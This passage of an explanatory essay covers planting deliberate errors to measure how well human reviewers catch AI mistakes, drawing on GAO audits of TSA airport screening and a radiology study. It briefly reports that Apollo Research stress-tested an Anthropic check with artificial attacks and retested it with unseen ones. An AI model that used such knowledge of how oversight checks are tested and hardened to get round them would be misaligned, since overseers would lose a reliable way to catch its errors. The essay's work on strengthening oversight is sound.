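The set of errors has to change over time. *Aviation Security*, an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, may replace images that nearly everyone detects and re-examine those that nearly everyone misses. Ghanem also advises keeping test sets secret and rotating them. Anthropic's check went through a similar process when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of the attacks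 to strengthen the check, and Apollo then retested it with others that Anthropic had never seen. The retest showed that the check had improved in general, not just against the attacks used to strengthen it.

Harm is easiest to prevent when the planted error exists only on the reviewer's screen, as in Anthropic's experiment. The software can record the decision, cancel it, and then show the real output for a proper review. But cancelling the decision can't prevent harm that happens outside the software, for example if a doctor sees a false test result and phones the patient straight away. A hospital could instead plant errors in the records of fictional patients, and should tell the doctor immediately afterwards. Organizations should start with work they can easily undo, in case the cancellation fails.

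Someone also has to keep the program running. GAO found that nearly 14% of American airports reported no results from projected images in fiscal year 2013. TSA said it had switched the images off for long periods because the software had not worked with some new X-ray machines.

### Deception and what staff should know

Planting errors without telling anyone could give the most natural results, but it means deceiving employees about their own work. Staff who find out may stop trusting their employer, or may suspect that every strange output is a test and so dismiss a real emergency. Chen and Howe told their participants about the extra targets because they believed a clinic would be unable to deceive professional radiologists.

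A reasonable compromise is for employers to announce that they will plant errors and explain how they will use the results, but keep the timing and content secret. Airports already do roughly this. Immediate feedback removes doubt about whether an alarm was real and lets people learn from what they missed. Employers should use the results mainly to fix the review process, for example by shortening sessions or reducing the number of prompts. Some airports reward or penalize screeners for their scores, which gives staff a strong reason to learn to recognize the fakes.

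Covert tests are hard to keep secret. GAO reports that TSA hired a contractor to repeat its local covert tests at 40 airports. Screeners did worse with the contractor's testers than with local ones, and officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. At seven of ten airports that GAO contacted, officials said they had trouble finding testers the screeners wouldn't recognize. An organization that tests AI oversight could have outsiders choose and insert the errors, so that reviewers can't learn about them from colleagues.

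### When the test makes people more alert

Reviewers may check more carefully when they are told about a test or when they come across planted errors. This is a serious problem if the organization plants errors for a month to measure its catch rate and then stops, because reviewers are likely to become less alert again. It matters less if planting is permanent, since the extra care then becomes part of ordinary work.

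An organization can measure this effect by randomly assigning some reviewers to see planted errors more often than others. Independent experts would audit a random sample of each group's work and count how many of the AI's own errors the reviewers caught. If the groups catch the same share, the planted errors have probably not changed how people work. If reviewers who see more planted errors catch a larger share of the AI's own errors, without rejecting many more correct outputs, the organization has a good reason to keep planting errors after the study ends.
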